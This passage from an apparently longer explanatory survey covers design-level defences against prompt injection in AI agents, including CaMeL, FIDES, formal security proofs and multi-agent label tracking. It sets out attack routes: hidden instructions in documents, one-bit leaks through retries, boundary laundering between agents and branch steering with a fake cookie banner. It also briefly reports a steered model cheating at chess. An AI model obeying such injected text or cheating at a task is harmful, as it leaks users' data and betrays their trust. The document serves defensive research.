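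Only indirect evidence suggests that tampering with these numbers could be dangerous. To make their chess-hacking teacher, Dubiński and colleagues added one vector to the activations at one layer of a Qwen model. The model then tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them. The researchers had full access to the model and could test many vectors, which an attacker who controlled only another agent might not be able to do.

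## Limiting what untrusted text can cause: CaMeL

The defences described so far mostly try to recognise hostile text or train a model to resist it. Developers can instead assume that some text will fool the model that reads it, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

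CaMeL builds on an idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, much as a programmer uses a variable without knowing its value.

### Sending Bob a document

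Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the original paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document, send it.
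2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a document name and an email address.
4. The interpreter stores both values and records that they came from the notes.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, the policy might allow an email only if the recipient is an address the user already trusts, and otherwise ask the user.

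Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files and send the document to an attacker. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it has no tools, so it can't delete anything. The interpreter runs only the steps in the program, and none of them deletes files.

The quarantined model can still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In Willison's 2023 design, the document would then go to the attacker, because the plan sends it to whatever address the model returns. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so it stops and asks the user.

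The attacker could also leave Bob's address alone and change the document's name. If Bob is a trusted recipient with permission to read the other document, the interpreter won't block the transfer, and Bob will get the wrong file.

### Tasks solved and cost

CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of 949 attacks succeeded when CaMeL ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures come from Visual Summary's *CaMeL*, a newsletter digest of the paper. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence.

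The loss can be much larger with the policies switched on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that policy checks halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. This is probably because paying a bill means using an amount and an account number from a document that someone else wrote, which a careful policy would reasonably flag.

A less demanding approach is to have a model check each action without letting it read the untrusted text. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave the checking model the user's request, the proposed tool call and a short summary of earlier steps. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time, and the agents completed only slightly fewer tasks. But the attacks were hand-written templates, and the check still relies on a model's judgement, so an adaptive attacker might do much better.

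### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, an old technique in computer security. Software attaches a label to data at its source, copies the label to everything derived from that data, and checks the label before an action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for trust and another for who may read it. When a model combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

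readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one file, and Bea, Carl and Dev may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES can then enforce two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if it depends entirely on trusted data, and a message goes out only if every recipient may read its contents.

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time and can look at trusted results as it goes. FIDES hides a result only when reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret. The planner can also ask an isolated model a yes-or-no question about hidden text. A policy may let the answer influence an action, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, but a wrong answer can still do damage if the question is whether a manager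 approved an invoice.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, when policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler labelled agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length.

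Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, treat CaMeL as one of six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Some of the patterns are very simple. A customer service bot can pick actions from a fixed list and never read the results. An agent collecting invoices can have a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then wrongly counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

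Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. Their patterns trade some of an agent's flexibility for security. The researchers also accept that an injection can alter permitted content. If an assistant plans to email today's schedule to the user's boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule.

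### What a security proof asserts

Unlike a benchmark, a mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind, but its usefulness depends on how it defines security.

The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for many agents. For example, if a user wants an assistant to send their availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, the assistant violates noninterference because an attacker can ask for a meeting and learn when the user is free.

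Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, which allows or blocks each action, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent leaks a pair of possible secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker can send it the same input in both cases and observe different behaviour. The agent is relatively secure if

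every pair (σ₁, σ₂) that the real agent leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks

where the reference agent may leak the pair in response to a different input.

The meeting assistant still counts as secure if it obeys an attacker's emailed order to send the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. It is not secure if it also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that code, because no email could get the code from the reference agent.

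Dongol's main theorem shows that injections add no leaks, whatever the agent's plan, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use at the moment the agent first reads untrusted text. Withdrawing the tools just after that moment is too late, because the model may follow the injected instructions before the tools are gone. The proof checker Isabelle verified this theorem and Dongol's verdicts on 25 small example agents.

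The theorem assumes that each injection can add only one action and that secret data doesn't affect when the model follows an injection. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

Even when the conditions hold, "relatively secure" is a limited guarantee. A monitor that blocks everything meets the definition. The definition doesn't cover injections that make an agent delete files without revealing anything, or systems of several agents. It also doesn't limit how much an attacker learns at once. For example, a reference agent might let people guess a secret number and tell them whether they are right. Some guess would distinguish any two possible numbers, so the reference agent already leaks the difference between every pair. The real agent therefore still counts as secure if an injection makes it reveal the number outright. Dongol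 gives a stricter definition that rules this out.

Dongol also modelled labels like CaMeL's on small agents with a quarantined model. In one example, a hijacked quarantined model could copy the user's private notes into a reply if there were no labels. Adding labels stopped every attack from leaking anything, but the monitor also blocked the legitimate reply. In another example, the plan sent a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages were harmless and passed the check, but a hijacked model could reveal one bit of the notes by choosing between them. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this, which Dongol didn't model.

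Garby and colleagues found a related gap in CaMeL's own tracking. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable called *rich* to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email if *rich* is true. An attacker can't write this program, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, but a guarantee has to cover any program the planner might write.

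The second gap lies outside the interpreter. CaMeL reruns failed programs, and whether a policy blocked a program can reveal one bit about a secret. An attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time by causing repeated failures. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a more restricted language to make programs easier to analyse.

Garby and colleagues designed such a language and used the proof checker Lean to verify that its interpreter tracks labels correctly, though the developer still has to choose the policies. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

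### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a system of several CaMeL agents can be insecure even if each agent is secure on its own.

They asked a three-agent system to send Julie a summary of some job applications over Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never received this text. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

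Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source, as long as the agents can use one result in their next request.

One solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which the planner can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something derived from a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they move between agents.

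The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among subagents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

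The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine successful attacks, all of which used boundary laundering. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knew that each agent ran CaMeL would concentrate on boundary laundering, so the small difference probably understates the value of multi-CaMeL.

Most of the drop in success rate comes from CaMeL itself. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

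Some of the failures show a drawback of keeping the planner away from the data. A subagent that couldn't find readings for the requested dates sometimes returned readings for other dates. The orchestrator had already written its program, so the program continued with the wrong readings. An ordinary orchestrator, which sees the data, might have caught the mistake.

Peters-Gill and colleagues configured no policies, so their tests show that attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but not that the system would have caught a false address. Their guarantee covers only tree-shaped systems, in which each agent takes instructions from one parent, and not systems whose agents write to each other as equals or share files. Their interpreter also inherits the untaken-branch gap that Garby and colleagues found.

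### Labels that survive a summary

In the experiment with forged archive records, a cheaper subagent's report often left out the main clue that a record was false. A label would not be lost this way, because software attaches it to the report whatever the model writes.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), software can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of everything the model read. If an agent reads fifty web pages and one private file, its summary is labelled both untrusted and private, even if it uses only one fact from one page. As agents exchange summaries, more data picks up restrictive labels, a problem known as label creep, and policies block more legitimate work.

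*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of label creep in networks of agents. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and the researchers counted the calls that ended up with a sensitive label. They compared each network with an ideal one in which agents could pass data directly to whichever agent needed it.

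With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points above the ideal when everything passed through a central orchestrator, 4 points above in a hierarchy of managers and 3 in a ring. It matched the ideal in a network where every agent could contact every other. A central orchestrator, one of the most common designs, does badly because once it has handled sensitive data, it passes the label on with everything it sends later.

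Each direct link needs monitoring, and five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced label creep, but no arrangement eliminated it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to remove labels. Their simulation used no language models and counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it shows which designs are better but not how much work a real system would lose.

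*SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels with every message and retrieval between agents. Its explicit rules allow an action blocked by a label only if the task requires it and the recipient is authorised. A model's explanation can't remove a label, however persuasive it is. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets subagents use tools freely until they read untrusted data, then restricts them.

### Agents that someone else runs

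*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested a case in which one agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to another. When the message went through the monitored channel, its label went with it and the system blocked the second agent's critical action. The design doesn't cover messages that agents send by another route, because labels work only where software tracks them.

An agent at another company is harder to deal with. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. An outside agent is in effect a tool whose code the developer can't inspect. It could label a false report as trusted and sign the label correctly. The developer can avoid this problem by treating everything the agent returns as untrusted.

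Secrecy has no such fix, because once an outside agent has received a private file, the sender's interpreter can't make that agent respect the list of permitted readers. The only reliable check happens before the file is sent, so the developer has to decide in advance what each outside agent may see.

### What CaMeL cannot restrict

Some tasks require an agent to take instructions from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. A planner that hasn't seen the list can't write a program for it. If other people can add items, following the list may mean following an injection.

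A planner can prepare for some possibilities in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner's programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The best version kept 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

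Those branches gave attackers a new opportunity. A typical plan included a step to dismiss any cookie banner, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it and reached the attacker's website while still following its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy could hardly have prevented it, because the interpreter has the coordinates of a click but no information about what the click will do.

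Someone also has to write and update the policies. If they are too strict, users face constant requests for approval, and Willison worries that users will start approving everything. An approval can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the email tool, and an injection uses up that approval before the planned message goes out. If the user approves the exact message instead, the injection can send only that message.

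False information in an ordinary report is a harder problem. CaMeL would have labelled answers based on the forged records as untrusted, but if outsiders can write to the archive, it would have given the true answers the same label. An orchestrator can use provenance to decide which claims to treat with care, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

Labels can also miss messages that arrive through channels nobody designed. An interpreter could have labelled the folder names in the Hugging Face incident as untrusted text from other agents, but only if its developers had realised that a list of folders could contain messages.
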